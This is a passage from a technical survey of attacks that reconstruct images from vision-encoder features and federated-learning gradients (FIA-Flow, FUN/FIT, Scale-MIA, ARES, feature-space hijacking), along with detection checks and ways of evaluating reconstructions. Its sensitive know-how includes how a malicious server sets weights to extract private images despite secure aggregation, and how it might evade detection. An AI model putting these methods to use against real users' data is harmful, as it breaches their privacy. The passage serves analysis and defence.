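Lines from many pairs pass through the same point, so the best prediction there is their average velocity. In theory, a point that follows these averages in small enough steps still ends at a realistic image.

The pixel that is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose that starting points are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, and that one of them is 0.6. At the start, 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely endpoints, so the average velocity points to 0.5. A single full step therefore lands on 0.5, the conditional mean.

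With two steps, the pixel first moves halfway, to 0.55. More of the lines through that point lead to 0.8 than to 0.2, so the second step moves it up to about 0.60. With five steps, the pixel reaches 0.80, while one that started at 0.4 would reach 0.20. The same trained network therefore produces a blurred average in one step and either 0.2 or 0.8 in five.

### FIA-Flow: align, correct, decode

FIA-Flow is the decoder that Ren and colleagues used on ResNet-50. With c as the code that Stable Diffusion's pretrained autoencoder gives an image x, it works in three steps:

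1. An alignment network turns the features into a first guess at the code, s. It begins by unfolding the channels into a finer grid, so that four values at one position can become a block of two by two positions. A U-shaped network with shortcuts between its two halves then combines coarse and fine information.
2. A flow-matching network v corrects the guess in a single step, ĉ = s + v(s, 0).
3. The autoencoder's decoder, Dec, turns the corrected code into the image x̂ = Dec(ĉ).

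Ren and colleagues train the alignment network first, with the loss

E‖s − c‖² + E‖Dec(s) − x‖₁

The first term compares the codes, and the second adds up the absolute pixel differences between the images. They then freeze this network and train the correction with

E‖v(p_t, t) − (c − s)‖² + E[LPIPS(x̂, x) + ‖x̂ − x‖₁]

where p_t lies on the line from the guess s to the true code c. The correction network is Stable Diffusion's own, adapted through a small trainable add-on called LoRA. Each stage runs for 64,000 batches of eight images, or 125 passes over the 4,096 training pairs.

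The sharpness of the result must come mainly from the LPIPS term, which is applied directly to the finished image. The flow-matching term can't explain it, because a single step from s returns the average of all codes that fit s, just as the pixel went to 0.5. In its default setting, FIA-Flow is therefore closer to the perceptual decoders of 2016 than its name suggests, though it uses a much stronger pretrained model. It also uses no random noise, so it returns one image for each set of features.

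On the last group of ResNet-50, the correction hardly changed PSNR but lowered LPIPS from 0.643 to 0.397. On DINOv2, it raised the share of reconstructions that ResNet-50 classified correctly from 9.2% to 42.8%.

Using five steps instead of one on ResNet-50 raised the share of images in which a vision-language model found the same main object from 18% to 37%. PSNR fell from 20.3 to 19.6 dB, and correct classifications rose only from 36.8% to 38.2%. An auditor who tested only the default setting could therefore underestimate how much a viewer can make out.

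Ren and colleagues also replaced the correction with a standard diffusion process. Only 4% to 5% of its reconstructions were classified correctly, whether it ran for 10, 50 or 200 steps. They attribute this to the randomness of diffusion, which they think suits generating varied images better than recovering a particular one. FeatInv also uses diffusion but was trained on all of ImageNet, and its much better results suggest that the training set-up mattered too.

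### A predicted starting region

Perera and colleagues' method, from November 2026, uses the features to determine both where generation starts and how it proceeds. It also works with the codes of a pretrained autoencoder. Its two parts are a feature uncertainty network (FUN) and a feature informed transport (FIT).

FUN first learns to predict the average code μ(z) for given features, using squared error. It then learns how far the true codes spread around this average. With r = c − μ(z) as the error of the average, and the first network now fixed, FUN predicts a covariance matrix Σ that minimises

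½ rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r + ½ log det Σ

The first term is large when the error exceeds the predicted spread, and the second is large when the predicted spread is needlessly wide. Σ describes how much each value in the code varies and which values vary together.

The striped shirts show why it matters how pixel values vary together. The average of the two pictures is grey, and every pixel in each picture differs from it by 0.5. A decoder that adds independent noise to each pixel may start from a pattern such as light, light, dark, light, which resembles neither shirt. It starts from faint stripes if the noise shifts neighbouring pixels in opposite directions.

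A full covariance matrix would be far too large. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has a code of 16,384 values, so Σ would have about 134 million separate entries. Perera and colleagues write Σ = AAᵀ and let each row of A link a value only to values at the same position and at nearby ones. The nearby positions are the 12 in a 5 by 5 window that come earlier in reading order. That leaves about 0.8 million entries to predict. It also makes a random starting point easy to draw:

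s = μ(z) + Aε

where ε is ordinary random noise. FIT then carries s to a finished code with a velocity network that sees the features at every step. Its loss is

E‖v(p_t, t; z, σ) − (c − s)‖²

Here σ is a map of the predicted uncertainty at each position, and it gives the network the amount of noise in the starting point. The autoencoder's decoder turns the finished code into an image. Drawing a new ε produces another image for the same features.

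The velocity network needs the features as an input. Without them, flow matching ensures only that the outputs as a group resemble real images, so a starting point drawn for one photograph could end at a realistic image that doesn't fit that photograph's features. If the network is given the features and ideally trained, its outputs for each set of features resemble, as a group, the real images that have those features.

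FIT starts from the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and fine-tunes all of them. New layers, initialized at zero as in a ControlNet, use the features to rescale and shift the network's internal maps at each position. Neither part needs a perceptual loss or decoded images during training.

### Five encoders under the same conditions

Published scores for different decoders are hard to compare because the training data, image sizes and encoders differ. Perera and colleagues rebuilt five earlier methods, trained them on the same 68,410 ImageNet images of 512 by 512 pixels, and tested them on 4,474 more. For FIA-Flow, they trained all of Stable Diffusion's weights instead of a small add-on, which improved its results on every encoder.

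Two of the five encoders, ConvNeXt and Swin, were classifiers. DINOv3 was trained on images without labels, and SigLIP 2 and PE-Spatial were trained on images paired with text.

The two simplest methods come from Zhang and colleagues. DO, short for "direct optimization", is a network that turns features directly into pixels, much like the first trained decoders. It is named after the white-box search over pixels that it replaces in the black-box setting. DB, short for "decoder-based", predicts a code and passes it through the decoder of a pretrained autoencoder. FIA-Align is FIA-Flow without its correction step.

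The results below are for DINOv3. Feature distance measures how far the encoder's features for the reconstruction are from the original features. CLIP agreement is the share of reconstructions that CLIP classifies the same way as the originals. The segmentation score measures how well the objects in the reconstruction match those in the original, as outlined by another vision model.

| Method | Network runs | PSNR | LPIPS | Feature distance | CLIP agreement | Segmentation |
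|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO | 1 | 20.0 dB | 0.678 | 0.278 | 22.2% | 9.5% |
| DB | 1 | 20.1 dB | 0.677 | 0.289 | 22.4% | 8.3% |
| FIA-Align | 1 | 21.3 dB | 0.461 | 0.148 | 43.4% | 26.0% |
| FIA-Flow | 1 | 21.4 dB | 0.218 | 0.051 | 76.1% | 62.1% |
| FIA-Flow | 5 | 20.9 dB | 0.207 | 0.052 | 77.4% | 60.4% |
| FeatInv | 20 | 15.8 dB | 0.375 | 0.063 | 72.0% | 51.6% |
| FUN and FIT | 20 | 20.6 dB | 0.193 | 0.041 | 79.7% | 64.5% |

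DO and the new method have similar PSNR, 20.0 and 20.6 dB, but LPIPS falls from 0.678 with DO to 0.193 with the new method. CLIP, which had no access to the features, classified 79.7% of the new method's reconstructions as it classified the originals, compared with 22.2% of DO's. Every method in the table used the same DINOv3 features, so testing them only with DO could lead someone to underestimate how much of a picture they reveal.

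DO is also a weak example of an averaging decoder. On ConvNeXt, its LPIPS was 0.648, compared with 0.421 for FIT's one-step average and 0.171 for FIT's normal setting. The one-step average also had a PSNR about 1 dB higher. As a rough estimate, half of FIT's improvement over DO came from a better average and half from generated detail. The pretrained image decoder alone explains little of the improvement, since DB has one too and did no better than DO.

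Weak baselines can make a new method look better than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, with only 4,096 training images, the baseline DO reached 7.1 dB on a deep layer of ResNet-50, while their diffusion method reached 23.9 dB. A plain grey picture could easily beat 7.1 dB. In the shared setting, on other encoders, DO always reached at least 19 dB.

FUN and FIT lead FIA-Flow by much less than they lead DO. They had the lowest LPIPS on all five encoders, but on SigLIP 2 the margin over five-step FIA-Flow was small (0.197 versus 0.199). On Swin, FIA-Flow's reconstructions matched the original features better. FIA-Flow or FIA-Align had the highest PSNR on every encoder, as expected from the perception-distortion trade-off.

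FeatInv's reconstructions look realistic but are inaccurate. It had the best score on every encoder for MUSIQ, which rates how an image looks without comparing it with the original. However, its PSNR was the lowest on every encoder, at 14.5 to 16.2 dB, and its LPIPS was about twice that of FUN and FIT. This is partly because FeatInv is designed to match features rather than copy the original image.

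### What each part adds

Perera and colleagues then changed one part at a time on ConvNeXt. The first four alternatives below change the starting point and keep FIT, and the last two keep FUN and change how the velocity network receives the features.

| Version | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Feature distance | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 20.78 dB | 0.171 | 4.19 | 0.052 | 65.9% |
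| Start: pure noise | 19.80 dB | 0.197 | 5.14 | 0.060 | 61.4% |
| Start: mean alone | 21.24 dB | 0.262 | 11.74 | 0.085 | 44.4% |
| Start: mean plus equal noise everywhere | 20.87 dB | 0.175 | 4.46 | 0.055 | 63.2% |
| Start: mean plus separate noise for each value | 20.81 dB | 0.176 | 4.50 | 0.055 | 63.4% |
| Velocity: no features | 20.42 dB | 0.212 | 5.89 | 0.070 | 56.7% |
| Velocity: features through a ControlNet | 20.73 dB | 0.179 | 4.55 | 0.056 | 63.9% |

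Starting from the mean alone gives the best PSNR but the worst scores on the other four measures. Many images fit the features, but a single starting point can lead to only one image, so the network has no basis for choosing among them. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere solves most of this problem and lowers LPIPS from 0.262 to 0.175.

The elaborate covariance adds much less. Predicting a separate amount of noise for each value was no better than using one amount for all. Modelling correlations between neighbouring values lowered LPIPS by another 0.005 and raised the segmentation score by 2.5 points. An attacker who kept the mean and the steered path but replaced the elaborate covariance with equal noise would lose little.

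Removing the features from the velocity network did more harm than starting from pure noise. The version without them resembles *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024), an earlier method for restoring damaged photographs. That method predicts the conditional mean, then turns it into a sharp image with a flow that doesn't use the damaged input again. It builds on a theoretical result that the best possible transport of this kind gives the lowest squared error achievable with perfectly realistic images. It is therefore designed to produce a sharp image close to the mean, whereas FIT is designed to sample at random from all images that fit the features.

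### Training time and sampling steps

On ConvNeXt, FUN and FIT together took 56 hours to train on an A100 GPU, and FIA-Flow took 103. Perera and colleagues attribute the difference to FIA-Flow's second loss, which requires decoding images and computing LPIPS throughout training.

Once trained, FIA-Flow is faster than FIT because it runs its correction network only once per image. FIT runs its velocity network 20 times by default, although ten runs gave an LPIPS within 0.001 of the default. Both are much faster than a white-box search such as DRAG, which takes about 33 minutes per run. Even FeatInv, which uses 50 steps per image, produced 10,000 reconstructions in about 12 hours on one L40, or roughly four seconds each.

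Perera and colleagues used a technique called reflow to get good images from fewer runs. They drew starting points from FUN, used the trained FIT to map each one to its finished code, and trained a second velocity network on these pairs. Each starting point in the pairs has one fixed destination. In the pixel example, 0.6 would always lead to 0.8, so the correct velocity at the start is 0.2 and a single step reaches 0.8.

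| Method | Training | LPIPS, 1 run | LPIPS, 5 runs | PSNR, 1 run | PSNR, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIA-Flow | 103 hours | 0.201 | 0.186 | 21.9 dB | 21.2 dB |
| FUN and FIT | 56 hours | 0.421 | 0.216 | 21.9 dB | 21.6 dB |
| FUN and FIT with reflow | 111 hours | 0.184 | 0.179 | 20.9 dB | 20.7 dB |

With reflow, a single run gives a lower LPIPS than FIA-Flow, but its PSNR is about 1 dB lower. The second round of training cancels out the hours saved. An attacker with a few thousand stolen feature maps may well prefer the slower version without reflow. The single run would be more useful for decoding a live stream.

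All these methods need a new decoder for each encoder and layer, and training one takes days at most. Perera and colleagues tested FIT only on ImageNet photographs and leave higher resolutions and specialised images to future work.

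## Training the encoder and decoder together in federated learning

A decoder usually has to reconstruct images from the features of an encoder that someone else trained for classification. In federated learning, the server sends the shared model to the devices, so a dishonest server can choose the encoder's weights. It can train the encoder to preserve the image and train a matching decoder at the same time.

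### AlexNet with frozen and unfrozen weights

Dosovitskiy and Brox measured how much an attacker could gain from training the encoder and decoder together. For each AlexNet layer, they trained the encoder and decoder again as an autoencoder, letting the AlexNet weights change too. At the higher layers, the error was much lower than with frozen weights. The autoencoder restored images almost perfectly from CONV5. Its reconstructions from the fully connected layers were still blurred, but far less than those from the frozen network.

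Dosovitskiy and Brox use this gap to estimate how much image information AlexNet loses by training on labels. Both encoders have the same architecture, so the gap can't come from the number of features. But it may overstate the loss, because joint training also lets the encoder arrange information in a form the decoder can use. Some of the gap may be detail that AlexNet keeps but the decoder fails to extract.

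An attacker who chooses the encoder's weights is still limited by its architecture. AlexNet's first layer moves its filters in steps of four pixels and then pools the results, which loses detail whatever the weights are. The autoencoder for CONV1 had quite a high error, and the one for CONV4 had the lowest. A deeper layer could have a lower error than CONV1 because each autoencoder was a separate network trained for its own layer, and the deeper ones could also learn a better image prior. The error fell a lot when Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the four-pixel steps, but an attacker who controls only the weights can't make that change.

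### Federated learning and secure aggregation

In each round of federated learning, the server adds up the weight changes that a group of devices reports. All the images the devices use in a round make up the global batch.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the devices' reports. Each device adds random numbers, called masks, to its report, and the masks cancel when the server adds the reports. Suppose two devices have changes of 3 and 5 to report for a weight, and agree on a mask of 7. One sends 3 + 7 = 10 and the other sends 5 − 7 = −2. The server gets the correct total of 8, but the reports don't reveal either original number.

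According to *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), people thought this kind of mixing was the main source of security in federated learning. The mixing does hinder a server that follows the protocol. Fowl and colleagues report that one of the best search attacks of the time recovered only 28% of the images in a batch of 48 from ResNet-50, even by a generous standard. But the masks only hide who reported what. The server can still choose weights that make each image affect a different part of the sum.

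### Recovering one image's features from a sum

The attack uses a property of fully connected layers known as linear leakage. A neuron in such a layer computes y = w · z + b from the features z, where w is its list of weights and b its bias. Let L be the training loss, and let g = ∂L/∂y be the error signal that reaches the neuron. For a single image, the gradients are

∂L/∂w = g · z and ∂L/∂b = g

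Dividing the first by the second gives z exactly, as long as g isn't zero. For two images A and B, the server sees only summed gradients, and the same division gives a weighted average of their features:

(g_A · z_A + g_B · z_B) / (g_A + g_B)

Fowl and colleagues separate the images by giving every neuron in the layer the same weights but a different bias. All the neurons then measure the same quantity, such as average brightness, and each responds only when it exceeds the neuron's own threshold. Suppose that images A, B and C have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9:

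| Neuron's threshold | Images that activate it | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B, C | g_A z_A + g_B z_B + g_C z_C | g_A + g_B + g_C |
| 0.4 | B, C | g_B z_B + g_C z_C | g_B + g_C |
| 0.7 | C | g_C z_C | g_C |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves g_A z_A and g_A, whose ratio is z_A. This works because the server also sets the next layer's weights so that each image's error signal is the same at every neuron the image activates. The range between two neighbouring thresholds is called a bin. The server can recover an image's features almost exactly if no other image falls into the same bin, however many images are in the sum.

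Fowl and colleagues placed these layers at the front of the network, where z is the image itself. This gives an almost perfect copy without a decoder, but it usually means adding layers to the model. Devices normally know the agreed architecture, so they can easily spot the change.

### How Scale-MIA works

Scale-MIA, the attack by Shi and colleagues, leaves the architecture alone. Many classifiers already have fully connected layers near the end, and linear leakage there gives the server the encoder's features. The server then needs a decoder to turn the features into pictures. The attack has four steps:

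1. The server trains an autoencoder on auxiliary images. Its encoder has the same architecture as the encoder in the shared model.
2. It runs the auxiliary images through this encoder and records the average feature value for each. From these averages, it works out thresholds that should put an equal share of images in each bin.
3. It copies the encoder's weights into the shared model, sets the next two layers for linear leakage, and sends the model to the devices. It keeps the decoder.
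4. When the summed update arrives, the server extracts the features bin by bin and decodes them.

The decoder trained with this exact encoder, not a substitute that might behave differently. The attack is also fast once training is over. Shi and colleagues reconstructed a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images in 0.22 seconds, while an older search attack took 462 seconds for a batch of 16.

Shi and colleagues recovered between 75% and 80% of a global batch of 300 images, whether the images came from 5 devices or 30. More devices therefore help protect the images only if they add more images to the sum. Secure aggregation still prevents the server from telling which device an image came from, though a picture of a face or a letter may reveal its owner anyway.

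The attack doesn't have to lower the model's final accuracy. In a test with 50 rounds of training, that accuracy was 73.0% without an attack, 73.5% after an attack in the first round, and 73.0% after attacks in the first five rounds. The attacks slowed training only at the start.

### How many images, and how accurate

Scale-MIA can fail when two images share a bin, and these collisions mainly determine how many images the server recovers. It can also fail when the decoder produces a poor image from the correct features, so the quality of the recovered images depends on the decoder.

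With k equally likely bins and n images, the chance that an image is alone in its bin is

(1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻¹

Shi and colleagues' main test on CIFAR-10 used a small convolutional network with 1,024 neurons in the leaking layer, which gives 1,024 bins. An image again counts as recovered if its PSNR is above 18 dB.

| Global batch | Expected share alone in a bin | Share recovered | Average PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
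| 64 | 94% | 93% | 28.6 dB |
| 128 | 88% | 90% | 28.4 dB |
| 256 | 78% | 85% | 27.3 dB |
| 512 | 61% | 71% | 26.7 dB |
| 1,024 | 37% | 48% | 25.2 dB |

The formula predicts the results well for small batches. For large ones, the server recovers more images than the formula predicts will avoid a collision, so some collisions must still produce a picture that passes the threshold. This fits Shi and colleagues' observation that when two images collided, one of them usually appeared twice and the other was missing. Collisions probably also explain part of the fall in average PSNR. A few reconstructions failed completely, perhaps because g_A and g_B had opposite signs and nearly cancelled, which would make the division unstable.

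A batch of one image has no collisions. With such batches, the server in Scale-MIA recovered every image, but the average PSNR was only 29.4 dB, a typical error of about 9 levels on the scale of 0 to 255. The attack by Fowl and colleagues, which recovers pixels directly, reached 150.6 dB on single images and 104.0 dB with batches of 256. Both results are effectively perfect copies, since rounding pixels to 256 levels gives a PSNR of about 59 dB. Almost all of Scale-MIA's error on single images therefore comes from encoding and decoding them rather than from linear leakage.

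Results on other datasets, with batches of 64, show the same separation:

| Dataset | Original image size | Share recovered | Average PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | 94% | 39.5 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 93% | 28.6 dB |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 89% | 25.0 dB |
| CelebA | 178 × 218, colour | 92% | 23.3 dB |
| ImageNette | 320 × 320, colour | 89% | 22.8 dB |

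The server recovered almost the same share of Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures as of CelebA faces, but the squared error for the faces was about 40 times as large. Larger and more varied pictures are harder to fit into a feature vector and to decode from it. Even an encoder trained for reconstruction loses a lot of detail if it has too few features or the decoder is too weak.

The choice of classifier also affects the share of images recovered and their quality, even with the same number of bins. With a vision transformer whose leaking layer had 512 neurons, the server recovered 77% of CIFAR-10 images in batches of 64, at 21.3 dB. With AlexNet and a leaking layer of the same size, it recovered 91%, at 29.1 dB.

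### Trading accuracy for fewer collisions

The thresholds work best if the server can predict how the average feature value varies between images. On Fashion-MNIST, this distribution was lopsided and the server estimated it poorly, so some bins received too many images.

Because the server trains the encoder, it can change how the features are distributed. Shi and colleagues replaced the ordinary autoencoder with a variational autoencoder, which adds a training penalty that pushes the features towards a bell curve. The average feature value then followed an almost perfect bell curve, so the server could place its thresholds more evenly.

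| Global batch | Recovered: ordinary | Variational | PSNR: ordinary | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 94% | 96% | 39.5 dB | 28.0 dB |
| 128 | 91% | 91% | 38.6 dB | 27.8 dB |
| 256 | 79% | 88% | 34.2 dB | 27.3 dB |
| 512 | 66% | 83% | 34.0 dB | 26.5 dB |

With a batch of 512, the variational version recovered about 87 more images, but the average squared error was between five and six times as large. With a batch of 64, it recovered only one or two more, and the error was 14 times as large. The penalty makes reconstruction less accurate because features that have to follow a fixed distribution can hold less information about the image. An attacker would therefore choose the variational version only for large batches, and only if rough images were good enough.

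### What Scale-MIA requires

Scale-MIA needs a malicious server that sends out a manipulated model, so an honest-but-curious server can't use it. The attack also needs suitable auxiliary images, though a few hundred were enough in some tests.

The model must have two consecutive fully connected layers for the server to manipulate. AlexNet has them, but the standard ResNet-50 has only one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some ResNets and vision transformers would need an extra layer. Adding it would visibly change the architecture, which Scale-MIA was designed to avoid.

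The success threshold of 18 dB is also lenient, since it corresponds to a typical error of about 32 levels out of 255. Shi and colleagues consider this enough to recognise the content. That may be true of a shirt or a frog, but meeting the threshold doesn't show that someone could identify a face or read a sign. They used lower thresholds of 14 and 10 dB for two of the older attacks in their comparison, so the shares of images recovered by those attacks are not comparable with Scale-MIA's.

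The attack is slightly less effective when devices train for several steps before reporting, because the server then has to estimate the gradients. With five local steps, the share of CIFAR-10 images recovered fell from 93% to 91% for batches of 64, and from 48% to 45% for batches of 1,024.

### ARES: replacing the decoder with an equation

If decoding causes most of the error, a better way to invert the features should improve the reconstructed images without changing the leakage step. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this without training a decoder or collecting auxiliary images.

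Their server gives the first convolutional layer random weights and sets the later ones to pass their input on unchanged. The features are then many random weighted sums of the pixels, with the negative ones set to zero by ReLU. To work back to the image, ARES describes it with the wave patterns of the discrete cosine transform. Most of these patterns have a strength close to zero in a typical photograph, so the server looks for a short list of patterns that explains the features. It minimises

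‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μ(Aα + b)‖₂

Here h is the recovered feature vector and α lists the strengths of the patterns. The matrix A describes how the random filters respond to each pattern, b is the filters' bias, and μ corrects for the average effect of ReLU. The first term adds up the absolute strengths, which favours images made from few patterns. The second term measures how badly the candidate image fits the features.

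Gong and colleagues compared ARES with Scale-MIA on CIFAR-10:

| Global batch | Scale-MIA | ARES |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 28.5 dB | 92.3 dB |
| 64 | 28.5 dB | 90.5 dB |
| 128 | 28.3 dB | 85.0 dB |
| 256 | 27.1 dB | 37.1 dB |

For batches of up to 128, the average ARES result is far above 59 dB, the level at which rounding hides the error. The gap between ARES and Scale-MIA shows that a server that sets the weights can recover almost the whole image from this network, and that the autoencoder leaves much of it unrecovered.

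For batches of 256, Gong and colleagues report an average PSNR of 37.1 dB over the whole batch, including images that collided. That average could combine many perfect copies with many useless mixtures, so a typical image may not have scored about 37 dB.

The network in this test was also easy to invert. Its first layer turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 12,288, and neither convolutional layer shrinks the grid. Even if ReLU removes half of these values, about 6,000 equations remain for 3,072 unknowns. ResNet-50's pooled vector would give at most 2,048 equations for 150,528 unknowns. Searching for a short list of patterns helps when equations are scarce, but probably not enough when there are so few. A trained decoder has a much richer image prior and may still be the better choice for ResNet-50.

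ARES also needs more control than Scale-MIA to get around secure aggregation. Gong and colleagues tested this by sending each of ten devices a different model. Each model had only a few active filters, which were unique to that device, so the devices' contributions stayed separate in the sum. The average PSNR was 53.7 dB for a global batch of 320 and 51.9 dB for 640. However, devices that compared their models would immediately notice the difference.

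*When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) instead attacks the aggregation step in decentralised federated learning. It works out candidate updates for individual participants from the sums, then inverts those candidates into images. Some of the wrong candidates still gave recognisable pictures, and the final quality also depended on the inversion method.

### Knowing whether an image was alone

Scale-MIA gives the server no certain way to tell which bins contain a single image. The decoder also produces a picture from a mixture of two feature vectors, and the server has no original images to compare it with.

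Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, developed an algebraic test that certifies when a bin contains exactly one record. Their attack moves the thresholds over several rounds until the test confirms that a record is alone, then recovers it exactly. It requires only the range of possible input values and no auxiliary data. They designed it mainly for tables of numbers, where a wrong record can look just as plausible as a real one. With images, attackers have usually checked results by eye, which works for an obvious blend of two pictures but is less reliable when a strong decoder makes every output look natural.

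The certificate applies to the input of a fully connected layer at the start of the network. In a classifier that begins with convolutional layers, a similar test at a later layer could at best confirm that the features belong to a single image, not that the decoder had reconstructed it correctly.

### Steering a device's encoder in split learning

In split learning, the device keeps the weights of its own layers, but a malicious server can still influence them because the device adjusts them using error signals from the server. The device can't directly see what task those signals are for. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi used this in a 2021 attack called feature-space hijacking.

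The server trains an autoencoder on auxiliary images, along with a discriminator that learns to tell the autoencoder's features from the device's. It then replaces the classification error signals it sends to the device with signals that push the device's encoder towards features that fool the discriminator. As training continues, the device's features become more like the autoencoder's, so the server's decoder can turn them into images.

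Hijacking makes the device's encoder imitate the server's, so the server can choose features that are easy to decode. FORA does the reverse, training a substitute to imitate the device's encoder. Both match only the overall distribution of features. Hijacking is easier to notice than FORA because the device receives error signals unrelated to the labels of its images.

### Detecting a manipulated model

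Scale-MIA leaves clear traces in the weights. Every neuron in the leaking layer has the same weights, and the biases increase or decrease steadily from one neuron to the next, a pattern that ordinary training almost never produces. Shi and colleagues suggest attacking in the first rounds, when weights can have arbitrary values, but even then, random starting weights would differ from neuron to neuron.

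*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) turns these traces into checks that a device can run before training. Some examine how different the neurons are, how many are linearly independent, how varied the weights are, and whether the biases are sorted. Others compare the loss and gradients on the device's own images with those of the last model it trained.

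With standard settings, the checks detected Scale-MIA in every run, on three datasets and with either 10 or 100 devices. In two of the settings with 10 devices, however, they wrongly rejected 34% and 24% of honest models, mostly because of the loss comparison. More cautious thresholds reduced these false alarms to about 4%, and the checks still detected nearly every attack.

Carletti and colleagues ran the attack with its published code, but an attacker who knew about the checks might adapt. Fowl and colleagues point out that a server could shuffle the bins and add random neurons that don't belong to any bin. Shuffling would defeat the check for ordered biases. Random neurons would make the layer look more varied, but the check's standard settings require about 80% of the neurons to be linearly independent. Meeting that requirement would leave only about a fifth of the neurons as bins, so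 the server would recover far fewer images from a large batch. The comparisons of loss and gradients might still reveal the attack.

ARES also gives all the neurons in the leaking layer identical weights, so the same checks should catch it. Most of its convolutional filters copy their input, and *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a quick check for such filters, which compares the largest weight in each filter with the sum of the others.

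The SEER attack avoids these patterns by learning the manipulation, so no weights look hand-made. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, so that the summed update preserves one image with a chosen property, such as being unusually dark, and cancels the rest. SEER can extract an image from a batch of 512. Carletti and colleagues still detected it in every run, because the gradients on the device's own images were much smaller than under the previous model.

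Wang and Li argue that a malicious server can recover images well only by leaving traces or relying on unrealistic conditions. SEER, for example, relies on batch normalisation, a technique that uses statistics of the whole batch and that many federated systems avoid. It also works much less well when devices train for several steps before reporting. Wang and Li conclude that such attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems with suitable detection. That conclusion is stronger for SEER than for Scale-MIA, which worked almost as well when devices took five local steps and so has to be caught by inspecting the model.

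These checks protect a device only if they run in software that the server's operator doesn't control. A company that supplies both the app and the server could leave them out. The checks also don't protect against a server that trains a decoder for the features of an ordinary classifier, because the model the device receives then has nothing unusual to detect.

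## Telling recovered detail from invented detail

A strong decoder can turn almost any features into a convincing photograph. The photograph may contain a scar, a number plate or a lesion, and its appearance doesn't show whether that detail came from the features or from the decoder's image prior. An auditor can usually check the detail against the original image, which an attacker doesn't have, but whether it counts as recovered can depend on which measure the auditor chooses.

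### How much a realistic picture proves

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, treat this as a question of probability. Let T mean that a reconstruction really reflects its target, and C that it looks convincing. The strength of C as evidence for T is the likelihood ratio

Λ = P(C | T) / P(C | not T)

In one illustration, genuine reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and spurious ones 90% of the time, because the generator makes almost everything look realistic. The ratio is 1.06, so seeing a realistic image should raise someone's confidence that the reconstruction is genuine from 50% to only 51%. A harder test is to use the reconstruction to pick the original out of 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, the ratio is 90, and a pass should raise confidence from 50% to 99%.

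Kamitani and Shirakawa also point out that polishing an output can't add information about the target. For example, FIA-Flow, the decoder by Ren and colleagues, sharpens its blurred first guess without using the features again, so the sharp picture contains no information about the original that was missing from the blurred one.

### Conflicting scores for the same features

Sharpening can still make existing information easier to use. These are Ren and colleagues' results on the last group of ResNet-50, where FIA-Align is their decoder without the sharpening stage:

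| Method | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Correct label from ResNet-50 | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | 13.60 dB | 0.453 | 0.711 | 27.3% | 9.4% |
| FIA-Align | 20.36 dB | 0.603 | 0.643 | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| FIA-Flow | 20.31 dB | 0.584 | 0.397 | 36.8% | 18.0% |

FIA-Align and FIA-Flow have nearly the same PSNR, but ResNet-50 correctly labels eight times as many of FIA-Flow's pictures. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would be right 0.1% of the time, so the features revealed many of the labels. Sharpening made that information usable by a classifier trained on sharp photographs. But ResNet-50 can label a picture of a spaniel correctly even if the pattern on its coat is invented, so a correct label doesn't show that the fine detail was recovered.

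Deep image prior has nearly five times the squared error of FIA-Align but six times as many correct labels. Part of this success is probably circular, because the method adjusts pictures until their ResNet-50 features match the leaked ones, and ResNet-50 is also the classifier used to score them. On features from DINOv2, a different encoder, only 1.3% of deep image prior's pictures got the right label, although FIA-Flow did better on DINOv2 features than on ResNet-50 features.

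Each kind of measure has its own blind spot:

| Measure | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR, SSIM | Wrong brightness, colour or position | Small details that matter |
| LPIPS | Missing texture, distorted shapes | Whether a sharp face or word is the right one |
| FID, MUSIQ | Blur and artefacts | Any mismatch with the original |
| Distance between re-encoded features | Pictures that don't fit the leaked features | Everything the encoder ignores |
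| Classifier, detector or segmentation model | Lost or unrecognisable objects | Details its task doesn't need |

Changing a 3 to an 8 on a number plate might alter 30 pixels in a 512 by 512 photograph. Even if each pixel changes by 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1, a reconstruction with a PSNR of 30 dB only drops to 29.7 dB. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, warns that a high SSIM may mostly reflect the background, and that an imperfectly reconstructed face can still identify someone.

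*TrustCLIP* (2026) uses the term "generative leakage" for a diffusion model's ability to rebuild revealing images from an encoder's features. It measures this with two learned similarity measures, LPIPS and DreamSim. Both score the image as a whole, so they don't show which details leaked.

### Different pictures with the same features

Running a reconstruction back through the encoder can reveal errors without access to the original image. If the resulting features are far from the leaked ones, the reconstruction must be wrong somewhere.

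A close match between the reconstruction's features and the leaked features is much weaker evidence. The two striped shirts from the earlier example have identical features, so a decoder that returns the wrong shirt still gets a perfect match, even though every stripe is in the wrong place. No test that uses only the encoder's output can distinguish the two shirts.

On ConvNeXt, Perera and colleagues found that images from FeatInv, a diffusion decoder, matched the features more closely than images from FIA-Align, with a feature distance of 0.073 compared with 0.122. But FeatInv's images matched the original images less closely. Their PSNR was 15.2 dB, compared with 21.8 dB for FIA-Align, which means their squared error was more than four times as large.

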